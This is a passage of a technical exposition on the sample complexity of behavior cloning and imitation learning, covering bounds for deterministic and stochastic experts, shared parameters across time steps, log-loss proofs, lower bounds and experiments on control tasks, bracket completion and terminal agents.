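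With continuous measurements, an exact state practically never recurs, so the tabular method has no demonstrated action to copy. When Sheebaelhamd and colleagues extended MA-BC to a simulated drone, they therefore had to pool samples from states within a distance δ of each other, and they have no guarantee for the resulting method. A large δ helped when data were scarce but did harm when there were more data, and the best δ was smaller with 100 samples than with 40. Their rule for deciding which nearby actions were compatible also used the true experts' controllers, which a real learner would not have.

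Rajaraman and colleagues answer that their bounds are worst-case. They say the optimality of behavior cloning does not imply that it outperforms other algorithms on the more structured problems seen in practice, and they list the extension beyond the tabular setting as an open question. They thereby concede most of the objection to the factor |S|. The factor H² remains, because the quadratic growth does not come from high dimension. The lower bound needs only three states: a common question, a rare question and elimination.

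The result does depend on each round having its own answer key. Another reviewer asked whether the results would change in environments that stay the same over time, and for the quiz they would. If question 17 had the same answer in every round, 50,000 demonstrations would give the learner 5 million chances to see it. Each rare question would come up about 100 times in the recordings, and the probability of never seeing it would be about e^(−100).

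## Policies that share parameters across time steps

A learner needs far fewer demonstrations when the expert's action in each state is the same at every time step. The general bound from the reduction, R·H·log|Π|/N, does not reflect this saving. Under that bound, learning one action for each of the 50 states in the recurring example still takes about 34,700 demonstrations. Foster and colleagues removed the factor H by proving that, if the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class, behavior cloning has a gap of order R·log|Π|/N in every environment. With log|Π| = 50·ln 2, or about 35, the example then takes about 350 demonstrations.

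### Counting bad runs instead of bad steps

The extra factor of H came from measuring a policy by its error rate per step. A more useful measure is ρ, the probability that the learner's policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run.

Suppose that in 1 run out of 10, one policy for the car is wrong at all 100 steps and another is wrong at a single step. Their error rates per step are 0.1 and 0.001, but ρ is 0.1 for both. For either policy, each demonstration reveals an error with probability 0.1, so the probability that 50 demonstrations reveal none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. Either policy loses at most 10 points on average, because a run without a disagreement loses no points and any other run loses at most 100.

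The derivation of the quadratic bound uses only the error rate ε, so for a given ε it has to allow for a nonexistent policy that is as hard to detect as the first policy and performs as badly as the second.

Keeping ρ throughout removes the problem. A policy that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ρ of runs matches all N demonstrations with probability (1−ρ)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−ρN). By the same union bound as before, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in the class that matches all the recordings has

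ρ ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N, and therefore J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ R·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

Foster and colleagues prove this, up to a constant, for classes that contain only deterministic policies. The algorithm is still behavior cloning, which picks the policy with the fewest wrong actions on the demonstrations. For policies that share parameters, the second factor of H was therefore an artifact of the analysis, not a weakness of behavior cloning.

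With 100 demonstrations in the environment with ten rare road conditions, the old bound on the gap is about 690 points, nearly seven times the total reward. The new bound is 6.9 points, and the actual average loss is at most 1.8 points.

### The proof for log loss

Neural network policies usually output action probabilities, so they rarely choose the expert's action with certainty. Foster and colleagues' main theorem covers these policies when behavior cloning minimizes log loss.

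**Log loss is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories.** The probability that a policy π produces a trajectory is

P₀(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(a_H|s_H),

where P₀ gives the starting probabilities and P the transition probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the environment are the same for every policy. The policy with the smallest log loss is therefore the one that makes the N recorded trajectories most probable as wholes. The data then consist of N independent samples, and the dependence between steps within a run causes no difficulty.

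**Maximum likelihood finds a policy close to the expert's.** Let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectories of some policy and those of the expert. For each trajectory, take the square root of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the expert. Averaged over the expert's runs, this square root equals 1 − D²/2. The product of N such terms, one for each demonstration, averages (1 − D²/2)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−ND²/2). Maximum likelihood can return the policy only if it makes the recordings at least as probable as the expert's own policy does, which means a product of at least 1. A non-negative quantity with a small average rarely reaches 1 (Markov's inequality), so this happens with probability at most e^(−ND²/2). Summing over the class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy has

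D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

**The probability of a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner controls the run.** In one case, the expert's actions are carried out and the learner's action is also sampled at each state. In the other, the roles are swapped. In both cases, the probability of a run in which the two actions match at every step is the product of the environment's probabilities and both policies' probabilities for those actions. Adding up all such runs gives the same probability of complete agreement, so ρ is the same too. This argument handles distribution shift without the factor of H that the older analysis incurred in moving from the expert's states to the learner's.

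**A small Hellinger distance means few disagreements.** When the learner drives, any trajectory with a disagreement has some probability p under the learner and probability 0 under a deterministic expert. It contributes (√p − 0)² = p to the squared Hellinger distance. All such trajectories together contribute ρ, so ρ is at most D². Foster and colleagues go through another distance and get the weaker inequality ρ ≤ 4D². Since the gap is at most R·ρ, their result is

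J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 4R·D² ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

In the recurring example, with δ ignored, using the squared Hellinger distance (ρ ≤ D²) requires about 690 demonstrations, while going through total variation distance would require about 6,900. The squared Hellinger argument needs a deterministic expert, since even a perfect copy of a stochastic expert would often draw a different action than the expert did.

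The published constants are conservative. For 95% confidence in the recurring example, 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/N gives about 3,070 demonstrations, while the counting argument gives 377. The counting argument applies here because the class contains only deterministic policies. For such a class, a single mismatch makes the log loss infinite, so minimizing either loss selects a policy that agrees with every demonstration.

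Foster and colleagues give another reason to prefer log loss, that training rarely finds the exact minimum, but their comparison measures the two losses in different units. They show that a policy can lose R·H·ε if its average number of wrong actions per step exceeds the minimum by ε, while exceeding the minimum total log loss per trajectory by ε adds only about R·ε to the bound. An excess of ε per step is Hε per trajectory, so in the same units the two penalties have the same order. Log loss has clearer advantages in practice, because gradient descent can minimize it directly and it works for stochastic policies. Both losses still require realizability. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without it, the error of log-loss behavior cloning can grow with H even with unlimited data.

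### Why the quadratic rate survives without sharing

The |S|H²/N rate for the tabular setting remains correct, because there the expert may follow a different rule at every step, which multiplies log|Π| by H. Writing Π₁ for the class of rules at a single step, and dropping constants, the bound takes four forms:

| Rewards | Shared parameters | Separate parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (R = 1) | log&#124;Π&#124;/N | H·log&#124;Π₁&#124;/N |
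| Dense (R = H) | H·log&#124;Π&#124;/N | H²·log&#124;Π₁&#124;/N |

One factor of H comes from the reward range and the other from the size of the class. Error compounding doesn't add a third.

In the recurring example, shared rules take about 350 demonstrations and separate rules about 34,700. The old bound also gives about 34,700 for separate rules, so the new analysis does not improve on it in that case. With a single braking threshold for all steps, where log|Π| is 3.9, about 39 demonstrations are enough, compared with 3,900 under the old bound.

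A policy can change over time and still share parameters across steps. Foster and colleagues give the example of a policy that scores each action using d known features and turns the scores into probabilities. The features may depend on the step, but their weights do not. Because the weights are real numbers, the class is infinite, and the proof replaces it with a finite grid of policies. Small errors in the probabilities can add up over H steps, so the grid must be about H times finer than for a single step. For d weights, this adds only about d·log H to the logarithm of the grid's size, and the squared Hellinger distance is of order d/N up to logarithmic factors. For richer classes that a fixed number of parameters can't describe, making the grid finer can increase its size much more, and the bound can again include a power of H.

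### Linear experts and the reason sharing helps

Three years earlier, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, had found the same difference for linear experts. A linear expert scores each action with a weighted sum of d known features and takes the action with the highest score. With dense rewards, behavior cloning has a gap of at most order dH²/N, up to logarithmic factors, when each step has separate weights, and they obtained dH/N when every step has the same weights. For the recurring example with 5 features, ignoring the logarithms, the first bound requires 5,000 demonstrations and the second requires 50.

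The linear rate comes from treating each run as a single classification example. The input is the whole sequence of H states, and the label is the whole sequence of H actions, which counts as wrong if any action is wrong. A known algorithm for linear classification keeps the probability of a wrong label at order d/N for any sequence length, again up to logarithms. Each wrong label loses at most H points. The bound for separate weights at each step follows from the same theorem, because H sets of d weights form one set of dH weights.

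Foster and colleagues describe this method as minimizing an empirical version of ρ. They extend the result from linear policies to any realizable policy class, and they minimize the log loss that engineers already use instead of running a specialized algorithm.

The 2021 paper also explains the linear rate by noting that each demonstration supplies H examples for learning one set of weights, so the error rate per step can fall by a factor of H. This explanation is right when mistakes are isolated and could occur at any step, because a long run then gives many chances to expose them, but it doesn't hold in general. In the icy-road example, longer runs do not lower the error rate, yet the linear bound still holds because the mistakes all fall in the few icy runs.

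### A lower bound of order H/N

With dense rewards, sharing parameters cannot remove the remaining factor of H. Foster and colleagues prove this with the environment of dry and icy roads, where a run stays in its starting state. The two possible experts both coast on a dry road, but on ice one coasts and the other brakes. Dry runs earn nothing, while each step of an icy run earns 1 point if the action matches the expert's.

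If none of the N runs is icy, the data are identical for both experts, and the learner can only guess. In the proof, a run is icy with probability 1/(56N), and the average gap is then at least H/(448N) for at least one of the two experts. Setting this probability to 1/(N+1) instead and calculating the gap directly gives about 0.18·H/N.

The lower bound also applies to interactive learners. A learner that starts its own runs and asks the expert what to do still encounters ice in the same fraction of runs, and it can't steer from a dry road to an icy one. Being able to recover from a mistake doesn't help, because one wrong action loses only one point. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either. So no method can improve on the order H/N for every policy class, although some can do better on particular classes or in particular environments.

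Since the proof uses only two policies, it does not show that the factor log|Π| is necessary. For the recurring example, the missing-mass argument from the tabular setting settles the number directly. Suppose the expert follows one rule at all steps, and the learner picks an action at random for each state that no demonstration contains. A run goes badly only if it visits such a state and the guess for that state is wrong. By the same calculation as before, but with the probability of visiting a state at any time during the run, the average gap is at most

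R·|S|/(2eN).

With 50 states and R = 100, 92 demonstrations are enough for an average gap of 10. But with 89 demonstrations, every learner has an average gap above 10 on a road with one common condition and 49 rare ones, each lasting for a whole run. The requirement is therefore between 90 and 92 demonstrations, compared with 4,200 to 4,600 when the rules may differ between steps.

The figure of 350 is about four times too high, and the discrepancy grows with the number of actions. With 200 actions instead of 2, log|Π| rises to 265 and the bound requires 2,650 demonstrations, compared with 183 from the missing-mass argument. The logarithm of the class size is a convenient measure for any finite class, but it does not always give the minimax rate. Foster and colleagues leave open which measure of complexity would do so.

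### Experiments with different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested the predictions on four tasks. For each task, they used a neural network as the expert, recorded N runs of H steps, and trained a new network to imitate the recordings. The new network had the same architecture as the expert, which ensures realizability. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total reward per run is at most 1, which corresponds to the sparse case. The bound then depends on H only if longer tasks need more complex policies.

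- In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right. The state consists of 17 numbers and the action of 6.
- In BeamRider, an Atari game, the policy sees the screen and chooses among nine actions.
- In Car, a simple driving game, the vehicle moves forward at every step and can change lanes to avoid obstacles. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal.
- In bracket completion, a small transformer receives the beginning of a string with three types of brackets and must complete it correctly with exactly H more symbols. A valid string earns 1 point.

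In Walker2d, the gap changed little across horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, it was slightly smaller at longer horizons, over a range of 50 to 300 steps. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer horizons helped because the total number of recorded state-action pairs, N·H, grows with H.

These flat curves are consistent with both the new bound and the old one. With normalized rewards, the old bound allows the gap to grow tenfold between 50 and 500 steps but does not require it to grow. The experiments are better evidence about these two tasks than about the bounds. Errors in these tasks evidently did not compound as they can in the worst case.

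Walker2d is also an awkward test of the theorem because its actions are continuous. The expert is deterministic, while the imitator samples from a Gaussian centered on its own prediction. Their actions practically never match exactly, so ρ is 1 and the bound holds however large the performance gap is. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* notes more generally that log loss and counts of wrong actions cannot guarantee successful imitation of a deterministic expert with continuous actions. The good result in Walker2d must therefore depend on something the theorem leaves out, such as small action errors doing little harm.

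In the other two tasks, the gap grew with H, slightly in Car and more clearly in bracket completion. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the policy rather than to compounding errors. Completing a longer bracket string requires a more complex rule, so log|Π| or its equivalent rises with H even though the transformer uses the same weights at every position.

To check this, they computed the logarithm of the product of the expert network's weight-matrix norms at each horizon. Earlier theory links this quantity to how hard a network is to learn. It rose with H for brackets and much less for Car, which is consistent with the gaps. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the quantity describes one trained expert rather than the whole policy class. The comparison also covers only two tasks. A direct test would lengthen the strings while holding the rule's complexity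 fixed.

In the experiments, mean squared error, an older choice of loss for behavior cloning, performed about as well as log loss in Walker2d and Car. In BeamRider, the imitator trained with squared error did not improve even with 500 demonstrations, but Foster and colleagues suspect that numerical problems or poor training settings were the cause.

The choice of loss affected how well performance could be predicted without running the policy. In one Walker2d training run with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps each, log loss on held-out demonstrations tracked the reward closely. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same held-out loss but quite different rewards. The estimated Hellinger distance tracked the reward in both cases, as the theory suggests.

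### Longer text and growing policy complexity

Next-token prediction is log-loss behavior cloning with shared parameters, because the same network produces every token of the text. If the only reward is 1 point for a correct final answer, then R = 1 and the length of the text matters only if it makes the policy harder to learn. Foster and colleagues therefore expect that the errors that build up in long generated texts come from the architecture, data or optimization, not from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

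Research on chains of thought, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, has found that sharing has a similar effect. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), an early framework by Malach learned each step separately, and its guarantees grew linearly with the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) instead applies one fixed rule at every step and shows that the number of examples needed can be independent of the chain's length.

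*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of training examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain when the learner sees every intermediate step. When the learner sees only the question and the final answer, almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur, depending on the class of rules. Imitation learning corresponds to the first, easier case because a trajectory always includes the expert's intermediate actions.

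Even when one network is used for all steps, longer recordings may contain situations that are harder to learn. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied this in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, using agents that complete software tasks by typing commands. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 59,400 recorded runs of a stronger model, varying how much of each run to imitate. They gave each trained model eight attempts at every task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark.

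| Tokens imitated per run, at most | 4,096 | 8,192 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |

Their analysis measures complexity by the number of policies that the recordings could distinguish. Let C(H) be the logarithm of that number when the learner sees only the first H decisions. Suppose the car always starts at 20 metres and its distance can rise or fall by at most 1 metre per step. The first decision shows only whether the expert brakes at 20 metres, so it divides the 51 thresholds into two groups, and C(1) = 0.7. Ten decisions can cover distances from 11 to 29 metres and distinguish 20 groups, so C(10) = 3.0. Longer runs can split groups but never merge them, so C(H) never falls as H grows. For a shared class it also never exceeds log|Π|,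 which is 3.9 here, so the result is consistent with the bound of Foster and colleagues.

For a model trained on the first H decisions, Dang and colleagues bound the excess imitation loss over the full run by

B(H) + constant·√((C(H) + log(2/δ))/N).

The first term, B(H), is the loss that can remain because the learner never sees the later decisions, and it is assumed not to increase with H. The second term is the error from having only N recordings, and it rises with C(H). It contains a square root because the analysis does not assume realizability. If B(H) falls quickly at first and slowly later, the sum can be smallest at an intermediate H.

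The formula fits the levelling-off after 12,288 tokens but does not establish its cause. It bounds imitation loss on the stronger model's own runs, not task success, and Dang and colleagues say it does not prove that the true error rises at long horizons. The constant could also be very large if a policy's early behavior reveals little about its later behavior. H here is the length of the recording used for training, while the test tasks stay the same, so the experiment measures the value of the later parts of a demonstration, not how the gap grows when the task gets longer.

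Dang and colleagues also tried training in two stages, first on the opening 8,192 tokens of every run and then on up to 16,384 tokens of selected long runs. Selecting the 75% of long runs whose later parts had the highest probability under the first-stage model raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126, while selecting the 75% with the lowest probability gave 114. Selecting the most and least probable halves gave 122 and 120, a difference within the variation between evaluations. Most of the improvement over one-stage training therefore did not depend on which runs they selected when they kept half of them.

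## Experts that choose their actions at random

A stochastic expert, such as a human driver or a language model that samples its next word, may take different actions in the same state on different runs. For such experts, no method can guarantee in general that the gap shrinks like 1/N with any fixed high probability. With dense rewards, the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap can also grow with H², even if the policy uses the same parameters at every step.

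A small variant of the car task shows why. Each run now begins at a junction, where the expert turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. Each step earns 1 point on the left road and nothing on the right, so the expert averages 60 points out of 100.

### Why random choices are harder to copy

For deterministic experts, the analysis used ρ, the probability that a policy disagrees with the expert at least once during a run. At the junction, even a perfect copy of the expert disagrees with it 48% of the time because both choose at random, so the bound R·ρ allows a gap of 48 points when the true gap is zero. A recorded right turn also doesn't rule out a policy that usually turns left.

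The learner has to estimate the probability that the expert turns left. If it copies the frequency of left turns in N demonstrations, its estimate has a standard error of 0.49/√N. An error of 0.01 in the probability changes the average reward by 1 point, so the typical error in average reward is about 10 points after 24 demonstrations and 4.9 points after 100. If the expert always turned left, one demonstration would be enough.

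Behavior cloning with log loss still comes with a guarantee, because the bound of order log|Π|/N on the squared Hellinger distance D² between the learner's and the expert's trajectories never needed a deterministic expert. The gap is at most R·√D², so

J(expert) − J(learner) ≲ R·√(log|Π|/N).

Suppose the expert in the recurring example brakes with probability either 0.3 or 0.7 in each of the 50 states, and each state's probability is the same at every step. There are 2⁵⁰ such policies, so log|Π| is about 35, the same as for deterministic rules. A gap of 10 now requires about 3,500 demonstrations, compared with 350 for a deterministic expert. Halving the target gap to 5 raises these numbers to 14,000 and 700.

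### A bound that depends on the expert's variance

The bound above treats every stochastic expert as equally hard to copy, but some random choices don't affect the reward. Foster and colleagues replace R with a measure of how much the expert's choices affect the reward.

Let Q(s,a) be the expected reward for the rest of the run if the expert takes action a in state s and then continues as usual. Let V(s) be the average of Q(s,a) over the expert's own choice of action. The difference V(s) − Q(s,a) is the expected loss from taking a instead of letting the expert draw an action. It is negative if a is better than the expert's average choice. The variance of the expert is the sum of the squared differences along one of its runs, averaged over runs:

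σ² = E[ Σₕ (V(sₕ) − Q(sₕ,aₕ))² ].

At the junction, the expert turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A left turn is worth 100 points and a right turn is worth 0, so V is 60. The squared differences from V are 1,600 for a left turn and 3,600 for a right turn, so σ² is 0.6 × 1,600 + 0.4 × 3,600 = 2,400. If both turns were worth the same, σ² would be zero. If the expert instead tossed a fair coin at each of the 100 steps to decide whether it earned 1 point or 0, with no effect on later steps, σ² would be 25.

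For behavior cloning with log loss, Foster and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

J(expert) − J(learner) ≲ √(σ²·log|Π|/N) + R·log N·log|Π|/N.

A deterministic expert has σ² = 0, because V and Q are equal for the only action it takes. The first term then disappears, and the rest is the bound for deterministic experts with an extra factor of log N.

An optimal expert also has σ² = 0, even if it acts at random, because it randomizes only between equally good actions. The slow 1/√N rate therefore applies to experts that sometimes choose suboptimal actions, as most human demonstrators probably do.

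Although σ² is a sum over H steps, it can't exceed R². The total reward of a run varies because the starting state, the environment's transitions and the expert's actions are all random. The law of total variance splits the variance of the total reward into a part for each of these sources, and σ² is the part due to the expert's actions. It is therefore at most the variance of the total reward, which Foster and colleagues bound by R². Because the total reward lies between 0 and R, its variance is actually at most R²/4, so σ² is at most 2,500 when R = 100. With sparse rewards (R = 1), σ² is at most ¼ for any horizon, and the bound on the performance gap depends on H only if the policy class grows with H.

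*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) uses the simpler form with R² in place of σ² and leaves open whether σ² could improve guarantees for experts with noisy feedback.

### How the proof works

For any run, let G be the sum of V(sₕ) − Q(sₕ,aₕ) over its steps. The average of G over the learner's runs equals the performance gap. The proof of this result, called the performance difference lemma, switches control from the expert to the learner one step at a time and adds up the expected loss from each switch.

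G averages to zero over the expert's runs, because the expert's choices are neither better nor worse than its own average. The average of G² is σ², because the term for each step has mean zero whatever happened earlier, so the cross terms average to zero.

The performance gap is therefore the amount by which the average of G changes when the runs come from the learner instead of the expert. A change-of-measure inequality limits this amount in terms of the Hellinger distance. Up to a constant,

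|E_learner[G] − E_expert[G]| ≲ √( (E_learner[G²] + E_expert[G²]) · D² ).

Only the expert's average of G² is known to be σ². If the learner's average were also about σ², the right-hand side would be √(σ²·D²), the first term of the bound. But the learner may reach unusual runs in which G is very large, since each of the H terms can be as large as R. Allowing for the full range of R·H would add a term of order R·H·log|Π|/N, which alone would require about 35,000 demonstrations in the recurring example.

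Foster and colleagues avoid this by truncating G. They show that on the expert's runs, the running total of G moves further from zero than a constant times R·log(1/ε) with probability at most ε. They then consider a driver who follows the learner's policy until the running total crosses that threshold, and the expert's policy from then on. This driver's G stays within order R·log(1/ε), so the change of measure adds only R·log(1/ε)·D².

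A handover can change the total reward by at most R. Handovers are rare on the expert's runs, so their probability on the learner's runs is at most of order D² + ε. Setting ε to about 1/N gives the second term of the bound, including its factor of log N.

### Two experts that no learner can tell apart

The first term can't be improved in general. The proof uses an environment with three states (a junction and two roads) and divides each run into blocks of K steps. Each block begins at the junction, and the choice made there determines the road for the rest of the block.

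There are two possible experts. One turns left with probability ½ + Δ at every junction, and the other turns right with that probability. There are two possible reward functions, one paying 1 point per step for blocks spent on the left road and the other paying the same for the right road. The learner never sees the rewards, so it can't choose the road that pays. It has to match the expert's probability of turning left, because it falls short of the expert if it turns left more often when the right road pays, or less often when the left road pays.

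The N demonstrations contain NH/K choices, and distinguishing the two experts reliably takes about 1/Δ² choices. If Δ is about √(K/(HN)), there is a substantial chance of confusing them. An error of Δ in the probability changes the average reward by ΔH, which is about √(HK/N). Each of the H/K choices in a demonstration can change the reward by at most K points, so it contributes at most K²/4 to σ². The total σ² is at most HK/4, so the loss is of order √(σ²/N).

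Foster and colleagues make this precise for any σ² between H and H². For every learner, at least one combination of expert and rewards produces a gap of at least c·√(σ²/N) with probability at least 1/8, where c is a constant. The result also covers interactive learners, because the car returns to the junction at fixed times whatever the learner does. Asking the expert therefore yields one sampled choice per block, as a recording does.

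Rajaraman and colleagues define interactive learning so that the expert reports the probability of each action it might take. One such answer at the junction would identify the expert. A computer program can report these probabilities, but a person usually can't.

The slow rate can occur even in stable, regular environments. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* proves a lower bound of order H/√N for offline learners when the dynamics are stable, the rewards are smooth and the expert's action probabilities are the same in every state.

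### Why H² returns, and when it does not

With one block per run (K = H), σ² is of order H² and the lower bound is of order H/√N. Reaching a gap of ε points then requires on the order of H²/ε² demonstrations. Sharing parameters doesn't reduce this number, since the class contains only two policies and each already uses a single rule throughout a run.

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists the known lower bounds as H/ε demonstrations for deterministic experts and 1/ε² for stochastic ones. The stochastic bound is of order 1/ε² when the total reward is at most 1, and H²/ε² with dense rewards.

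The H² appears because estimating a probability to within ε/H takes about (H/ε)² samples. Compounding errors do not contribute, since the learner makes only one choice per run, in a state that every demonstration contains. If the horizon in the recurring example doubles to 200 and the target stays at 10 points, the requirement rises from 3,500 demonstrations to 14,000. If the target also doubles, to 20 points, the requirement stays at 3,500.

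Many tasks don't stake the whole run on a single choice. Foster and colleagues define the signed recoverability μ̃ as the largest absolute value of V(s) − Q(s,a) over all states, actions and steps. It limits how much one action can change the expected total reward, in either direction, if the expert acts afterwards. Each step contributes at most μ̃² to σ², so σ² ≤ μ̃²·H. When μ̃ is a constant such as 1, the bound becomes

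√(H·log|Π|/N) + H·log|Π|/N,

up to the factor of log N, and for a fixed target the required number of demonstrations is again linear in H.

The next table gives the requirement for the recurring example with log|Π| held at 35. The values include both terms of the bound, with the constants set to one and log N dropped.

| Expert | σ² | Demonstrations for a gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0 | 350 |
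| Stochastic, with μ̃ = 1 | at most 100 | 480 |
| Stochastic, with the largest possible variance | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Stochastic, using R² in place of σ² | 10,000 | 4,200 |

So an expert whose individual choices have small consequences is only slightly harder to copy than a deterministic one. The figure in the last row is higher than the earlier 3,500 because it includes the second term.

Ordinary recoverability μ counts only actions that are worse than the expert's average, and it can be much smaller than μ̃. Suppose a driver starts in a slow lane that earns no points. At each step, the driver has a 0.01 probability of moving into a fast lane, which earns 1 point for that step and every remaining one. Staying in the slow lane for one more step loses at most 1 point on average, so μ is at most 1. Moving over at the first step earns 100 points, about 63 more than the driver's average total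 of 37. The variance σ² is about 1,300, far above the maximum of 100 when μ̃ = 1. Foster and colleagues leave open whether a small μ is enough for a linear requirement.

### Copying action frequencies in the tabular setting

Four years before these results, Rajaraman and colleagues had proved a guarantee for stochastic experts in the tabular setting that falls almost as fast as 1/N. Their algorithm, MIMIC-EMP, copies the frequencies of the expert's recorded actions separately for each state and step, and picks an action uniformly at random where it has no recording. These frequencies minimize the log loss, so MIMIC-EMP is a form of behavior cloning. Its average gap is at most of order

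|S|·H²·log N/N.

The older reduction can't give this result, because the total variation distance it relies on shrinks only at a rate of √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions. The new bound doesn't depend on |A|.

The proof compares policies that share the same random draws, a technique known as coupling. Imagine that before any demonstration, the expert fills in a table with an endless list of actions for every combination of state and step, each drawn from its own probabilities. Whenever a demonstration reaches a state at some step, the expert takes the next unused action on that list. The demonstrations have the same distribution as ordinary ones, but two imaginary policies can now use the same table:

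- The "first-action" policy always takes the first action on the list if a demonstration has revealed it, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random.
- The "oracle" policy always takes the first action on the list, whether or not a demonstration has revealed it.

Averaged over all possible tables, the oracle policy performs exactly as well as the expert, because each of its actions is drawn from the expert's probabilities. The first-action policy performs exactly as well as MIMIC-EMP on average, because MIMIC-EMP in effect picks a recorded action at random, and a randomly picked action has the same distribution as the first one. A run meets each combination of state and step at most once, so it never uses the same list twice.

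The average gap of MIMIC-EMP is therefore the average difference between the oracle and first-action policies. The two policies act identically until a run reaches a state that no demonstration contains at that step, and from then on the difference is at most H points.

The proof then bounds the probability of reaching such a state. If the expert is in a given state at a given step with probability p, the oracle policy also reaches it with probability p, and all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1−p)ᴺ. For a deterministic expert these events are independent, so their joint probability is p(1−p)ᴺ, which is at most 1/(eN). Here both events depend on the same table, so the proof bounds their joint probability by the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at most log N/N. Summing over |S| states and H steps and multiplying by H points gives the bound.

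The lower bound of order |S|H²/N for deterministic experts also applies to the larger family of stochastic experts, so MIMIC-EMP has the best possible average gap up to a factor of log N. In the recurring example, with separate rules at each step, MIMIC-EMP's upper bound guarantees an average gap of at most 10 with about 670,000 demonstrations.

### How an average can fall faster than the typical error

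The tabular bound is consistent with the lower bound of order 1/√N, even though the three-state environment is tabular, because the two results concern different quantities. The tabular bound applies to the gap averaged over all possible datasets, where datasets that make the learner better than the expert cancel those that make it worse.

At the junction, the frequency of left turns in the demonstrations is right on average, so the gains and losses of a learner that copies it cancel, and its average gap is exactly zero after any number of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, however, the learner falls at least 5 points short of the expert for about 18% of datasets and beats the expert by at least 5 points for about 18%. The lower bound of Foster and colleagues concerns the size of such shortfalls, which shrinks like 1/√N.

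The cancellation depends on the learner being free to copy any frequency. Suppose the learner knows that the expert turns left with probability either 0.55 or 0.45, and the true value is 0.55. After 100 demonstrations, maximum likelihood picks the wrong value about 16% of the time and then loses 10 points when the left road has the reward. It never turns left too often, so no gains offset these losses, and the average gap is 1.6 points. The extra knowledge about the expert makes the average gap larger than it is with plain frequency copying. Foster and colleagues suspect that the 1/N rate for averages is specific to tabular problems and does not extend to policy classes in general.

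An engineer who trains a policy on a single dataset can't rely on the cancellation. For stochastic tabular experts with separate rules at each step, Foster and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance is at most of order H|S||A|·log(HN/δ)/N. Combined with the R·√D² bound, this result guarantees a gap of at most 10 with 95% confidence after about 25 million demonstrations. This number and the 670,000 for the average gap both come from upper bounds, so part of the difference may come from looseness in those bounds.

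## Using known dynamics or a simulator to need fewer demonstrations

In the tabular setting, a learner that knows how the environment responds to each action can reduce the worst-case gap from order |S|H²/N to order |S|H^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman and colleagues showed this for deterministic experts that may follow a different rule at every step. For these experts, a learner with only demonstrations cannot improve on the H² dependence.

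In the quiz that ends with the first wrong answer, a learner that knows where each answer leads can infer the expert's answer in every round but the last, because no recorded run ends in elimination.

Knowing the dynamics helps the learner in two ways. It can plan, choosing an action in a state that no demonstration contains so as to return to states the expert visits. It can also simulate the expert's action thousands of times wherever the demonstrations show it, to see where the expert would have gone next.

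Behavior cloning uses neither known dynamics nor a simulator. Every policy that matches the demonstrations has the same log loss, whatever it does in unseen states, so exploiting the dynamics requires a different objective.

### Matching how often the expert does what

Let d_t(s,a) be the probability that the expert is in state s and takes action a at step t. The expert's value is the sum of d_t(s,a)·r_t(s,a) over all states, actions and steps, so a policy with the same probabilities has the same value, whatever the rewards are. The learner estimates d_t(s,a) by the fraction of demonstrations that contain the pair (s,a) at step t. Because the dynamics are known, it can compute these probabilities for any policy, and it picks the policy whose probabilities are closest to the estimates.

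Adversarial imitation learning treats this as a game between two programs. One searches for a reward function under which the learner does worst compared with the demonstrations, and the other improves the learner's policy under that reward. The best-known version, Ho and Ermon's GAIL (2016), uses neural networks for both the reward and the policy.

The bound for plain frequency matching takes three steps:

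1. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the loss at step t is at most the total variation distance between the expert's and the learner's frequencies at that step.
2. The expert's own policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy is at least as close to the recorded frequencies as the expert's true frequencies are. By the triangle inequality, the total distance between learner and expert is at most twice the distance between the true and the recorded frequencies.
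3. The recorded frequency of a pair with probability p is off by at most √(p/N) on average. A deterministic expert uses at most |S| pairs at each step, and the sum of these errors is largest when all the pairs are equally likely, where it is √(|S|/N).

The factor of ½ in the total variation distance cancels the 2, so the average gap is at most H√(|S|/N). In the recurring example, a gap of 10 takes 5,000 demonstrations. That number stays the same if the horizon doubles and the target remains 10% of the available reward, but halving the target quadruples the number to 20,000.

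The slow 1/√N rate is a weakness of plain matching itself. Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the method could not reach their faster rate. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this with a two-state environment in which the method's performance gap is of order H/√N.

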